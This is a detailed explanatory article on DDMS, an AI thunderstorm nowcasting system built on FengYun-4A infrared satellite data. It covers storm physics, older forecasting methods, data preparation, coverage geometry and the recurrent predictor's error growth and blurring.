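# DDMS, an AI system that forecasts thunderstorms four hours ahead from satellite images

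## Why thunderstorms are hard to forecast a few hours ahead

DDMS (Deep Diffusion Model for Satellite Data) is an AI system that forecasts thunderstorms over China and neighboring countries up to four hours ahead. It takes two hours of infrared images from FengYun-4A, a Chinese weather satellite, generates images for the next four hours at intervals of about 15 minutes, and marks the storm clouds in them. The forecasts cover about 20 million square kilometers. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology (Shenzhen), the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the China Meteorological Administration, the national weather agency, built the system.

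When HKUST announced DDMS on January 28, 2026, its main claim was that the system could forecast thunderstorms four hours ahead, while accurate forecasts of such storms had often reached only 20 minutes to two hours. *Hong Kong scientists launch AI model to better predict extreme weather* (Zhou, 2026), a Reuters article, reported the same figures. Two hours may not have been the limit before DDMS, since other groups have built systems with a similar range to DDMS, but no one disputes that the problem is hard.

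Meteorologists call forecasting the next few hours of weather from current observations nowcasting. A forecast's lead time is the interval between when it is issued and the moment it describes. Definitions of nowcasting differ on the maximum lead time. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) sets the limit for rain at two hours, while the review *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction* sets it at six. The claim for DDMS is that its forecasts are still accurate enough to act on four hours ahead, but there is no agreed threshold for how accurate that is.

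### The life of a thundercloud

Thunderstorms come from convection, in which warm, moist air rises fast enough to build thunderclouds. Rising air expands and cools, at first by about 10 °C per kilometer. Once it is cold enough, its water vapor condenses into cloud droplets. This releases heat, so the air then cools more slowly, by perhaps 5 °C per kilometer on a humid summer day. If the surrounding atmosphere cools faster than that with height, the rising air stays warmer and lighter than its surroundings and keeps accelerating upward. A storm therefore needs moisture, cold air aloft and something to start the air rising, such as a hillside or a sea breeze.

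An ordinary storm cell (one updraft with its cloud and rain) lasts roughly half an hour to an hour from first growth to decay. While it grows, almost all the air in it moves up. At 10 meters per second, its top climbs 10 kilometers in about 17 minutes. The cell matures when raindrops and ice become too heavy for the updraft to hold. They fall and drag air down with them, and evaporating rain cools that air further, so an updraft and a downdraft exist side by side. The heaviest rain and most of the lightning and hail come at this stage. But the cold air from the downdraft spreads along the ground beneath the cloud and cuts off the warm air feeding the cell. The rain then weakens, and the cloud decays into a sheet of ice crystals.

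The cold air that ends one storm cell can start others, because its leading edge pushes under nearby warm air and lifts it. A cluster of storms can therefore last many hours longer than the individual storms in it, especially where wind that changes with height keeps the updrafts and downdrafts apart. The same separation lets a few single storms, the rotating ones known as supercells, last for hours. According to the Chinese agency, as reported by Meteorological Technology International, severe convection occurs mostly in larger convective cloud systems or in isolated clusters.

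Over the four hours of a forecast, nearly all ordinary thunderstorm cells die out, and nearly all the cells present at the end are new. Forecasters can therefore reasonably hope to predict only roughly where a cluster of storms will be and whether there will be more or fewer storms. Even that is difficult because convection is non-linear, so a small difference in conditions can have a large effect. The same air can produce a harmless cloud or a storm ten kilometers tall, depending on a slight difference in how strongly it is pushed upward.

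### Moving the present pattern along

The simpler of the two older methods is extrapolation, which moves the present rain or cloud pattern along its recent path. Software compares the last few images, estimates how far and in which direction each part of the pattern has shifted, and continues the motion. Let $R$ be the rain rate at a point, $\mathbf{u}$ the velocity of the pattern and $S$ the rate at which rain strengthens or weakens as it travels. Then

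$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla R = S.$$

Plain extrapolation sets $S$ to zero. If the velocity is also constant, the forecast for a place $\mathbf{x}$ after a lead time $\tau$ is just the rain that now lies upstream of it:

$$R(\mathbf{x}, t+\tau) = R(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{u}\tau,\, t).$$

Forecasting from motion alone leaves out the term that describes how a thundercloud grows, rains out and collapses. *Self-clustered GAN for precipitation nowcasting*, which presents an alternative AI approach, likewise notes that such forecasts take no account of evaporation or condensation. Ravuri and colleagues note that the methods weather services use typically work by moving radar rain fields along, and that they struggle with convective initiation, the formation of new storms.

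If a storm cell moving at 40 kilometers an hour dies out 50 minutes after a forecast is issued, it will have traveled about 33 kilometers. A forecast that extrapolates its motion still places it 80 kilometers away at two hours and 160 kilometers away at four, more than three hours after it died out. A town at the far end of that path gets a false warning. If a new storm forms beside another town in the third hour, that town gets no warning. Even if the original cell had lasted, a ten-degree error in its estimated direction would put the forecast position about 7 kilometers off after one hour and 28 kilometers off after four.

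The standard open tool for extrapolation is pySTEPS, a free software library that Dai Kuai, the first author of the DDMS paper, and his colleagues used as one of their baselines (existing methods to compare a new one against). In its probabilistic mode, pySTEPS adds random variation to the pattern as it moves it across the map, fastest in the small details, since these become unpredictable soonest. This produces many alternative forecasts, in some of which a given storm fades while in others it grows. The spread among them is a useful guide to the uncertainty, but because the variation is random, it can't show which storms will actually die. Extrapolation is still hard to beat over the first half hour, because most of the rain now falling will still be falling a little further on, and it is quick and needs little computing power.

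### Computing the atmosphere

Numerical weather prediction (NWP) forecasts the weather by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. The computer divides the air into a grid of boxes, starts from an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each, and calculates how these change in short time steps. Unlike extrapolation, NWP can in principle predict new storms forming and existing ones dying out, because it simulates how warm, moist air rises and produces rain under the right conditions.

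Weather models that divide the atmosphere into boxes need a lot of computation to forecast thunderstorms. An updraft may be only a few kilometers across, so the boxes have to be about a kilometer or two wide to represent it even crudely. Halving their width quadruples the number of boxes over a given area, and the time step usually has to halve as well, so the calculation takes eight times as long. Collecting the observations and running the model takes time, which shortens the warning. The model also needs a while to develop realistic clouds from its starting state, so its first hours are often the least useful for forecasting thunderstorms.

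The deeper problem is the data a model starts from. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), which describes an American AI system, points out that numerical models represent rain, hail and lightning imperfectly and that it is hard to give these the right starting values. Weather stations are often tens of kilometers apart, and no instrument routinely measures the wind and humidity throughout a growing cloud. A model can therefore easily start with a storm in the wrong valley, or with no storm at all.

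Errors of this kind grow. If an error $e_0$ doubles every $T$ hours, then after $t$ hours it has become

$$e(t) = e_0\, 2^{t/T}.$$

If the error in a forecast of an individual storm doubles every hour, which is a plausible round number, it grows sixteenfold in four hours. Halving the initial error might take a whole new network of instruments, and the forecast would still reach the same error only one hour later. Errors in the large-scale pattern of highs and lows take about a day or two to double, which is why a forecast can correctly predict a cold front several days ahead but miss a thunderstorm the same afternoon.

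Extrapolation starts out accurate but deteriorates fast, while numerical weather prediction (NWP) starts out poorly and deteriorates more slowly. Somewhere in the first few hours the two are about equally good, though neither is very good, and meteorologists sometimes call the stretch from two to six hours a gray zone. The old forecasting range of 20 minutes to two hours fits extrapolation much better than NWP models, which routinely run for days ahead and are weakest near the start. It therefore seems odd that The Standard's *HKUST develops AI model to warn of severe weather* attributes that range to the costs of numerical models, their sensitivity to chaos and the gaps in their data. HKUST's own text can be read the same way.

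An AI system offers a middle option between the two. A neural network can learn from years of past images how storm clusters typically grow and decay, and so make some estimate of the missing term $S$ without a full physical description of the air. Dai and colleagues designed DDMS for this purpose. How much a network can learn about growth and decay depends on what its images show, and therefore on the choice of instrument.

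### What radar and satellites observe

Weather radar sends out microwave pulses and measures the echoes from rain, snow and hail. For small drops, the strength of the echo rises with the sixth power of the diameter, so a raindrop one millimeter across returns about 16 billion times as much as a cloud droplet one-fiftieth as wide. Radar therefore maps rain very well but barely detects young clouds. Researchers commonly date the birth of a storm from the first echo above 35 to 40 dBZ, the unit of echo strength, and by then the cloud has been growing for some time. Radar coverage is also incomplete, because mountains block the beam and the open sea has few radars. Because the Earth curves, even a beam aimed just above the horizon is about four kilometers up at a distance of 200 kilometers. Dai said at the press briefing that terrain and the composition of the precipitation easily affect radar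 signals, which often reveal a change only after convective clouds have formed.

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, about 36,000 kilometers up, so it can image the same region continuously. Over thick cloud, the radiation its infrared sensors measure comes from near the cloud top and indicates how cold the top is. Since air gets colder with height, a growing storm shows up as a patch that is cooling quickly. A top that climbs at five meters per second rises 4.5 kilometers in 15 minutes and cools by about 30 °C, often before any substantial rain has reached the ground. Afzali Gorooh, Delle Monache and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic nowcasting of geostationary satellite infrared brightness temperature*, stress the broad coverage of these instruments, which is most valuable where ground networks are sparse. But infrared images show the top of a thick cloud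 and very little of what happens below. The layer of ice cloud left by a storm that has died out can stay cold long after the rain has stopped, and it can hide new cells growing underneath.

Satellites can show a thunderstorm developing before radar does, but the lead is more often tens of minutes than hours. A cell that will be raining in four hours has usually not begun to form, so there is no cloud top to measure. Wu (2026), in the China Daily article *HKUST-developed AI model 'able to forecast storms 4 hrs ahead'*, writes that satellite data reveal changes "hours or days in advance", much earlier than radar or automatic weather stations, but this cannot be right for an individual thunderstorm. For the remaining hours, a system like DDMS has to rely on large cloud systems that already exist and on what its network has learned about how such systems develop.

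### From preprint to announcement

Dai and colleagues posted the preprint *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* on April 16, 2024, long before the press conference, and kept revising it until December 2025. An earlier version, probably from February 2025, compares DDMS with two baselines, and the June 2025 version compares it with four, so the claim that DDMS beats existing methods rests on different comparisons in different versions. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper in December 2025 with a slightly different title, ending in "a deep diffusion model for satellite data".

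Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine, reported the China Meteorological Administration's account of DDMS on January 6, 2026, and the state broadcaster CGTN also covered the work. The agency's notice on the World Meteorological Organization's website, *Satellite Data powers new breakthroughs in weather forecasting research*, describes extending the "effective lead time" to four hours. HKUST announced the system on January 28, when the agency and the Hong Kong Observatory were already testing it. In October 2026, China released a convection model that, like DDMS, uses two hours of Fengyun-4 input to forecast up to four hours ahead, according to Xinhua's *China unveils first Fengyun satellite AI models for extreme weather* (2026), though the report does not call it DDMS.

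These accounts differ on whose system it is. HKUST describes a team under its own leadership, and Zhou names Su Hui, a professor there, as head of the project. In the agency's version, the central figure is Wang Jingsong, director-general of its National Satellite Meteorological Center, who worked with researchers from the universities. According to the preprint's statement of author contributions, the coding was done by Dai, who was then at Harbin and has since moved to HKUST as a postdoctoral fellow. Three other authors, Li Xutao, Ye Yunming and Yu Demin, belong to Harbin's school of computer science. Most of the programming was therefore probably done at Harbin.

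The weather agency supplied the satellite data and employs four of the authors: Wang, Xian Di and Qin Danyu at the satellite center, and Fang Junying at the Institute of Tropical and Marine Meteorology in Guangzhou.

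## What the satellite measures and how the data were prepared

DDMS uses only one kind of measurement, the infrared radiation that reaches the FengYun-4A satellite at wavelengths around 10.8 micrometers, about 20 times longer than those of visible light. The satellite's Advanced Geostationary Radiation Imager, a scanning camera, collects this radiation and records 14 wavelength bands, or channels. *Efficient Forecasting of Geostationary Infrared Brightness Temperature Sequences* (Dai, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the DDMS team, lists three visible and near-infrared channels, three short-wave infrared, two mid-wave, two for water vapor and four long-wave. DDMS uses channel 12, one of the four long-wave channels. According to *Instrument*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database, the camera sweeps continuously east and west, steps northward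 between sweeps, and covers the whole side of the Earth visible from the satellite every 15 minutes.

### From radiation to temperature

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer one gives off more. For a perfect emitter at temperature $T$, Planck's law fixes the amount $L$ at wavelength $\lambda$:

$$L = \frac{2hc^2}{\lambda^5}\,\frac{1}{e^{hc/\lambda k T}-1},$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ the speed of light and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. The satellite measures $L$, so software solves the equation for temperature instead:

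$$T_b = \frac{hc/\lambda k}{\ln\!\left(1 + 2hc^2/\lambda^5 L\right)}.$$

$T_b$ is the brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the radiation the satellite measures. At 10.8 micrometers, the constant in the numerator is about 1,332 kelvins (K; temperature in kelvins is degrees Celsius plus 273). Thick cloud, sea water and vegetation are within a few percent of perfect emitters at this wavelength, so their brightness temperature is close to their actual temperature.

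The amount of radiation falls steeply as the emitting surface gets colder. These are round figures for a summer day on which the air cools by 6.5 K per kilometer of height:

| What fills the pixel | Height | Brightness temperature | Radiation, relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm ground or tropical sea | 0 km | 300 K (27 °C) | 100% |
| Low cloud | 2 km | 285 K (12 °C) | 79% |
| Mid-level cloud | 7 km | 255 K (−18 °C) | 45% |
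| Storm top | 14 km | 210 K (−63 °C) | 15% |

Desert ground at noon can pass 320 K, and the tallest tropical storms drop below 200 K.

The camera is precise enough for these differences. Its sensitivity is 0.2 K at 300 K, according to *Advanced Geostationary Radiation Imager (AGRI)* by China's National Satellite Meteorological Center (NSMC). A storm top emits much less radiation, so the same noise corresponds to roughly 0.7 K there, but this is still much less than the 30 K or so that a fast-growing top can cool between consecutive images. *Intercalibration of FY-4A AGRI Thermal Infrared Channels against AHI Channels* (Jiang and Xin, 2023) compared the long-wave channels with those of Japan's Himawari-8 satellite in January and July 2020 and found channel 12 (10.3 to 11.3 micrometers) well calibrated.

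Meteorologists favor this part of the spectrum because clear air is nearly transparent to it, whereas water vapor and carbon dioxide absorb strongly at many other infrared wavelengths. In humid tropical air, the remaining absorption can still lower the measured ground temperature by several degrees. The coldest readings, which come from storm tops, are the least distorted because hardly any water vapor lies above the storms.

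The channel also works equally well at night. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, who built an AI model to reconstruct visible-light images from infrared ones, note that visible light can't provide continuous observation because there is none after dark. At 10.8 micrometers, the sun delivers less than a hundredth of the radiation that warm ground emits, and most surfaces reflect only a few percent of that sunlight. A cloud therefore looks much the same at noon and at midnight, which is useful for forecasting storms through the evening. The infrared channels show less detail, however, resolving features of four kilometers, while the camera's visible channels resolve features of half a kilometer to a kilometer.

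The cold patch that marks a growing storm stops cooling and starts to spread once the cloud top reaches the tropopause, which is between 10 and 17 kilometers up depending on latitude and season. Above that level the air no longer gets colder with height, so the rising air soon loses its buoyancy and flows out sideways into a flat sheet of ice cloud called the anvil. An anvil that starts with a radius of 10 kilometers and spreads at 10 meters per second in every direction grows from about 20 pixels to more than 400 in an hour, while its temperature changes little.

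Weather services used this signal long before DDMS. ASNIP (2026), the final report of a project comparing satellite nowcasting products for Africa, describes a widely used program called Rapidly Developing Thunderstorms. The program finds storm cells by applying an adaptive temperature threshold to images taken at 10.8 micrometers, then predicts where the cells will move in the short term.

A single temperature per pixel is not enough to distinguish some clouds. For example, if a thin ice cloud at 220 K and an altitude of 12 km lets through half of the radiation from 300 K ground, the pixel reads about 269 K, the same as for a thick cloud at 5 km. A cold cloud top also does not guarantee rain underneath.

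### What satellites add to radar, and what they lose

Satellites can detect a storm's growth before radar does. *Segmentation of Convective Initiation Based on Spatio Temporal Feature*, a paper on spotting new storms, reports that Sun and colleagues used FengYun-4A data to build a detector that gives 17 to 40 minutes of warning. It catches 80% of new storms, and fewer than 34% of its alarms are false. This warning helps with forecasting the next hour, but it is at most a sixth of the four hours DDMS tries to cover.

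For the later hours of the forecast, the satellite's coverage probably matters more than its early detection of storms. A storm system moving at 60 kilometers an hour that will reach the coast in four hours is now 240 kilometers out to sea, where even the lowest beam of a coastal radar passes more than five kilometers above the water. The satellite observes storms there as well as it does over land. In *Radar Composite Reflectivity Reconstruction Based on FY-4A Using Deep Learning* (2022), Yang, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to fill the gaps in radar coverage by estimating the missing echoes from FengYun-4A images and terrain.

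The satellite's pixels are four kilometers across, while weather radars commonly resolve about a kilometer and repeat their scan every five or six minutes. The coarser pixels make young storms much harder to pick out. Suppose a new cloud two kilometers across has a top at 270 K and the ground around it is at 300 K. The cloud fills a quarter of a pixel, and its radiation mixes with that of the bare ground to give a reading of about 293 K. That is only about 7 K colder than the ground, and a patch of low cloud could easily produce the same reading.

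With the slower scans, a storm cell that lasts half an hour appears in only two or three images, and one moving at 40 kilometers an hour travels 10 kilometers between images. The camera can scan the China region alone in about four minutes, so the same instrument could take images more often, at least over part of the area.

FengYun-4A viewed China at a slant from above the equator, so the top of a tall cloud also hid ground to the north and appeared to be over it. A cloud top 14 kilometers high appears about 7 or 8 kilometers too far north at Hong Kong and 15 at Beijing. Meteorologists can correct for this if they know the cloud's height. Without a correction, even a forecast image that perfectly matches the later satellite image would be two or three pixels off on the ground in northern China.

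Radar and satellites have such different strengths that it makes sense to use both. In *Multi-source thunderstorm nowcasting with AI*, slides on work at the Swiss weather service, Leinonen, Hamann and Germann (2023) describe training a network on every combination of five sources: radar, satellite images, lightning detections, numerical weather prediction and a map of terrain height. Radar was the dominant source. Satellite data helped with every hazard they forecast, lightning data helped mainly with lightning, and terrain added little. They suspected that numerical forecasts would be more useful at longer lead times.

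This is the most direct evidence available on the value of each source, and it favors radar, but it is not a fair test of the choice of satellite images for DDMS. Switzerland has a dense radar network, and the forecasts reached only about an hour ahead. The team also scored its hail forecasts against Swiss radar data and its heavy rain forecasts against radar combined with rain gauges, which gives radar an advantage as a predictor. The ranking could well be different for forecasts three hours ahead over the South China Sea, though nobody seems to have run the same experiment there.

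*Skillful short-term forecasting of clouds with a cascade diffusion model* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the skill of its satellite cloud forecasts partly to using several kinds of input. DDMS uses only one of the camera's 14 channels, without radar or numerical forecasts. Two of the unused channels respond to water vapor, so they carry some information about the moisture available to storms before any cloud forms. Using one channel keeps the system simple and lets it run on a stream of images alone, but it probably makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate than they could be where other data exist.

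### From satellite images to training examples

The June 2025 version of *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* describes the data in detail, and the earlier version gives the same figures. Dai and his colleagues used channel 12 images with a nominal pixel width of four kilometers, one every 15 minutes, and arranged them in six-hour sequences of 24. The network receives the first eight images and predicts the other 16, the last of which is four hours after the latest input. Some other systems use a longer history. For example, the model of Afzali Gorooh and colleagues uses six hours of satellite images to predict the next six, according to CW3E, the California research center where they work.

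The team then cut the images into crops of 256 by 256 pixels, nominally 1,024 kilometers on a side. This saves memory, because a six-hour sequence of full frames, each 1,280 by 730 pixels, holds 22 million values, while a cropped one holds 1.6 million. But clouds move in from outside the crop. At 40 kilometers an hour they travel 160 kilometers in four hours, so in the final image about a sixth of the crop contains weather that was outside it when the forecast began. The network could only have learned to predict that part by guessing from the clouds nearby.

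This procedure produced 441,895 sequences for training and 4,355 for validation. Many of the training sequences must share images or parts of images. HKUST gives the training period as 2018 to 2021, and four years contain at most 5,844 separate six-hour blocks. A full frame has enough pixels for about 14 crops. If the crops came from frames of this size, cutting them without overlap would give about 83,000 sequences, less than a fifth of the total. Overlap does no harm in itself, since it shows the network the same storm at different stages and in different positions, but it means the data contain far fewer distinct storms than examples.

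HKUST says the team tested DDMS on samples from May to August of 2022 and 2023. The training data came from different years, so the network could not score well by remembering near-copies of the test sequences. HKUST describes these months as spring and summer, so its claim of stable performance "throughout different seasons" seems to rest on those two seasons alone. Testing in these months is sensible because much of China gets most of its thunderstorms then, but it remains unclear how well DDMS forecasts in winter, when cold ground and snow look more like cloud in the infrared.

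DDMS worked with images from one camera at one viewing angle for nearly all of the training period and all of the test period. WMO's *Satellite* records that the satellite reached its operational position on April 16, 2018, and NSMC's *FY-4A Satellite* places it at 104.7° east until its regular service ended on March 5, 2024. Forecasting methods can therefore be compared without changes in camera or viewing angle affecting the results, but this doesn't show how well the network would handle images from another satellite.

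### Do the forecasts cover 20 million square kilometers?

The stated coverage of 20 million square kilometers seems too large at first. A frame of 1,280 by 730 pixels has 934,400 pixels, which at 16 square kilometers each would cover only about 15 million square kilometers. The average pixel would have to cover 21.4 square kilometers to reach 20 million.

In fact it plausibly does, because a pixel measures four kilometers across only directly below the satellite. Each pixel takes in a fixed angle, and farther away that angle spreads over more ground, both because the distance is greater and because the line of sight meets the surface at a slant. If $H$ is the satellite's altitude of 35,786 kilometers, $d$ its distance from the pixel and $z$ the angle between the line of sight and the vertical at the ground, the pixel's area is

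$$A = 16\ \text{km}^2 \times \left(\frac{d}{H}\right)^2 \frac{1}{\cos z}.$$

This gives about 19 square kilometers at Hong Kong and 26 at Beijing, where the patch measures roughly 4.2 by 6.3 kilometers. The required average of 21.4 square kilometers occurs about 32 degrees of arc from the point below the satellite, which is a reasonable middle distance for a map of China.

Adding up the area of the whole frame confirms this. Suppose the images keep the camera's own grid, the longer side of the frame runs east to west, and the frame is centered on the satellite's longitude. A frame stretching from 10° to about 41° north then covers close to 20 million square kilometers, and one from 15° to 50° covers 22 or 23 million. The stated figure is therefore credible for images in the original grid. If the team had first redrawn the images on an even four-kilometer grid, the frame would cover 15 million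 square kilometers.

The same geometry limits how far south the forecasts can reach. HKUST lists the region as China, Korea, Southeast Asia and surrounding areas, and its main example is a storm over the Beijing area in July 2023. A frame of this height that includes Beijing can't extend south of about 9° north, so it would cover Vietnam and most of Thailand but not Singapore or Indonesia. HKUST's announcement mentions recent floods in Bali and southern Thailand as reasons for building such a system, but Bali would be well outside the frame, and most of southern Thailand would be at its edge or beyond it.

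### Why a network trained on crops can forecast the whole map

The network never processed a full frame in training, but it can forecast from one because it is fully convolutional. A convolutional layer consists of small filters, often three pixels by three. The computer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the nine pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and moves on to the next patch with the same nine weights. This works on an image of any size, and a full frame has about 14 times as many filter positions as the images used in training.

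A fully connected layer works only on images of one size because it has a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels. For a single crop, that comes to 4.3 billion weights. Leinonen and colleagues used the same convolutional approach as DDMS in their rain forecasting model, which they trained on maps of one size and applied to larger ones.

Forecasts for the full frame should be a little better than those for crops, at least away from its borders, because the full frame includes clouds that would have entered a crop from outside. The strip of unpredictable weather along each crop's edge remains only at the edge of the map.

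But the network applies the same filters at every location, so unless it receives a map of terrain or coordinates along with the images, it has no direct way to learn that storms tend to form over a particular mountain range in the afternoon. It also has to treat a pixel near Beijing like one near Hong Kong, even though the Beijing pixel covers about 40% more ground and a storm moving from south to north takes correspondingly longer to cross it.

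## How a recurrent network makes the first forecast

DDMS makes each forecast in two stages. In *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*, Dai and his colleagues call the first stage the satellite predictor. This predictor turns the eight observed images into a first version of the next 16. A diffusion model then restores the detail this version lacks.

The predictor is a recurrent network, which means that it reads the images in order and keeps a memory, the hidden state, that it updates after each one. If $x_t$ is the image at step $t$ and $h_t$ the hidden state after it, then

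$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

with the same function $\phi$ at every step. The memory matters because one image shows how cold a cloud top is but not how it got there. A patch at 230 K may have been at 260 K a quarter of an hour ago, in which case it is probably a growing storm, or it may be an old anvil that has stayed at 230 K for two hours.

### How each image changes the memory

The predictor uses a kind of recurrent network called a ConvGRU (convolutional gated recurrent unit). The DDMS team took it from Ballas, Yao and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deeper into Convolutional Networks for Learning Video Representations*, who built it to recognize human actions in video and write captions. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of something passes through. Their unit has two gates:

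$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z * x_t + U_z * h_{t-1})\\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r * x_t + U_r * h_{t-1})\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh\big(W * x_t + U * (r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)\\
h_t &= (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}$$

The $W$s and $U$s are filters whose weights the network learns in training, $*$ is convolution, and $\odot$ multiplies two maps pixel by pixel. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ converts it to one between −1 and 1.

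The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old memory goes into the candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$, a proposal for the new memory. When $r_t$ is zero, the proposal depends only on the new image. The update gate $z_t$ sets how far the memory moves toward the proposal. When $z_t$ is zero, the memory stays the same, and when it is one, the proposal replaces the old memory.

Suppose the memory of a pixel is a single number, the filters cover only that pixel, and the input runs from 0 for ground at 300 K to 1 for a cloud top at 200 K. With made-up weights, let the update gate be $\sigma(2x-h)$, the reset gate $\sigma(x+h)$ and the candidate $\tanh(1.5x+rh)$. A storm top at 220 K arrives over the pixel, and by the next image it has moved on:

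| | Storm top, 220 K | Warm ground, 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Old memory | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Update gate $z$ | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Reset gate $r$ | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Candidate $\tilde{h}$ | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| New memory | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The storm raises the memory from 0.20 to 0.74 in one step, but the warm ground lowers it only to 0.65. With these weights, the memory rises quickly when a storm appears and falls slowly afterward. Training could just as well produce a unit that does the opposite. In the real network, each pixel has many such memory values, which can respond to different things, and the filters also take in neighboring pixels.

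### Several grids at once

The predictor's recurrent units keep 64, 128, 192 and 256 numbers for each position on their grids. An encoder condenses each image into coarser and coarser maps, which have fewer positions but describe each one in more detail. A decoder then expands the maps back into a full-size image. Skip connections copy maps from the encoder directly to the decoder, because coarse maps lose the exact outlines of clouds.

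The coarse grids let the network follow fast storms. A filter three pixels wide can shift a pattern in the memory by only one pixel per image. On the original grid that is 4 kilometers in 15 minutes, or 16 kilometers an hour, which is slower than most storms. If each level halves the resolution, as is usual in such networks, the four levels can follow motion of up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 kilometers an hour.

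An experiment in Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), *Convolutional LSTM Network*, shows how much it matters that memory can pass between neighboring pixels. The task was to predict the motion of handwritten digits drifting across a small image. A two-layer network with memory filters five pixels wide had an error of 3,734 on the paper's scale. With memory filters one pixel wide, which prevented memory from passing between pixels, the error rose to 4,783, even though the network had slightly more weights. This was only slightly lower than the error of 4,832 for a network without any convolution.

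### Feeding each forecast back in

After the eighth image there are no more observations, so the predictor uses its own output as the next input. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PredRNN*, give the usual scheme for such networks. Leaving out details of the memory, and with eight input images, it is

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \begin{cases} f(x_t, h_{t-1}) & \text{if } t \le 8\\ f(\hat{x}_t, h_{t-1}) & \text{if } t > 8,\end{cases}$$

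where a hat marks a predicted image. Only the first of the 16 forecasts follows directly from an observed image. The last one, for four hours ahead, follows from a chain of 15 earlier predictions.

Any mistake in one image therefore affects all the later ones. If each step adds a new error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $g$, the error after 16 steps is

$$e_{16} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g^{16}-1}{g-1}.$$

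If each step adds an error of 1 K, the total error is 8 K if old errors shrink by a tenth at each step, 16 K if they stay the same and 36 K if they grow by a tenth. If they double every hour, the rough rate used earlier for individual storms, the total reaches 79 K. That is nearly the whole temperature difference between a storm top and warm ground, so the forecast would contain almost no information about where a particular storm is.

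The forecast can deteriorate as early as the second image. In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) trained a network to predict the next frame of ordinary video, then fed that frame back in to predict another. Their accuracy figures imply that the mean squared error roughly tripled from the first predicted frame to the second. For that second frame, repeating the last real frame was more accurate than using the network's prediction. The network had trained only on real frames, so it had never had to handle its own slightly faulty output as input.

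Wang and his co-authors reduce this mismatch with scheduled sampling, a technique from earlier work. Early in training the network mostly receives the real previous frame, and as training goes on it receives its own prediction more often. They also hide some observed input frames early in training, which forces the network to rely on its memory instead of just the latest image.

The memory offers some protection because it still holds information from the real observations after they stop, but each step overwrites part of it. About 44% of the memory from the eighth image survives 16 steps if the update gate averages 0.05, but only 3% survives if it averages 0.2.

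A network could avoid the chain by producing all 16 images at once. Mathieu and his co-authors tried this with eight frames and call it a much harder problem. Wang and colleagues add that networks without recurrence run faster but often miss connections between distant frames. The supplement to *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* describes accumulated error as a weakness of recurrent models, so the DDMS team knew about the problem when it chose a recurrent network.

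### Why the forecast blurs

Dai and his colleagues trained the predictor to minimize the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between predicted and observed values. This choice determines what the network forecasts when its input is consistent with several outcomes.

Suppose that in 40% of the past cases that looked like the present one, a certain pixel held a storm top at 210 K four hours later, and in the other 60% it held low cloud at 280 K. For a forecast $q$ between those temperatures, the expected error is

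$$0.4\,(q-210) + 0.6\,(280-q) = 84 - 0.2\,q.$$

The expected absolute error is 42 K for a forecast of 210 K and falls steadily to 28 K for a forecast of 280 K. The best single forecast is therefore 280 K, which omits the storm despite its 40% chance of occurring. In general, the median, the value with half of the possible outcomes on either side, minimizes the expected absolute error.

A network trained on squared error, the other common choice, predicts the mean instead. Here the mean is 252 K, the temperature of a mid-level cloud that occurs in neither case. Mathieu and colleagues identify this averaging as a cause of blurry video prediction and note that absolute error reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

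The forecast can omit a storm even when the storm is certain to exist. If a storm is 40 kilometers wide and its center is equally likely to end up anywhere along a 100-kilometer line, even the pixel in the middle of the line has only a 40% chance of lying under the storm. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error therefore shows no storm anywhere. In this simple case, the forecast omits a storm once the range of its possible positions exceeds twice its width. In the earlier extrapolation example, a ten-degree error in direction to either side gives a range of about 56 kilometers after four hours, which is enough to remove any storm less than 28 kilometers across.

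Small storms therefore disappear first, along with small cold spots inside larger clouds, while large cloud systems remain as smooth shapes. Their edges also soften, because real outcomes cover a range of temperatures and the median changes gradually from one pixel to the next. In the supplement to the DDMS preprint, Dai and his colleagues report that the predictor's images become blurrier at longer lead times, and they attribute this to the absolute-error training.

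A larger network or more data would sharpen the image only by making the future less uncertain. Even a network with the exact probability of every outcome would produce a smooth image, because a smooth image minimizes the error. In 2015, Shi and colleagues similarly suggested that blurring was the only way to limit the error from uncertainty in their rain forecasts at longer lead times. The blur is reasonable as an average, but it removes severe storms from the map, which makes the map of little use to a forecaster who needs to know whether such storms are likely.

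### The earlier models

HKUST and the Hong Kong Observatory, the city's weather service, introduced convolutional recurrent networks to rain forecasting, developing ConvLSTM in 2015 and TrajGRU in 2017. Lee, Leung and Wong (2026), of the Observatory, recount this work in *Developments and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence in Rainfall Nowcasting*. TrajGRU has run in real time in Hong Kong since 2020.

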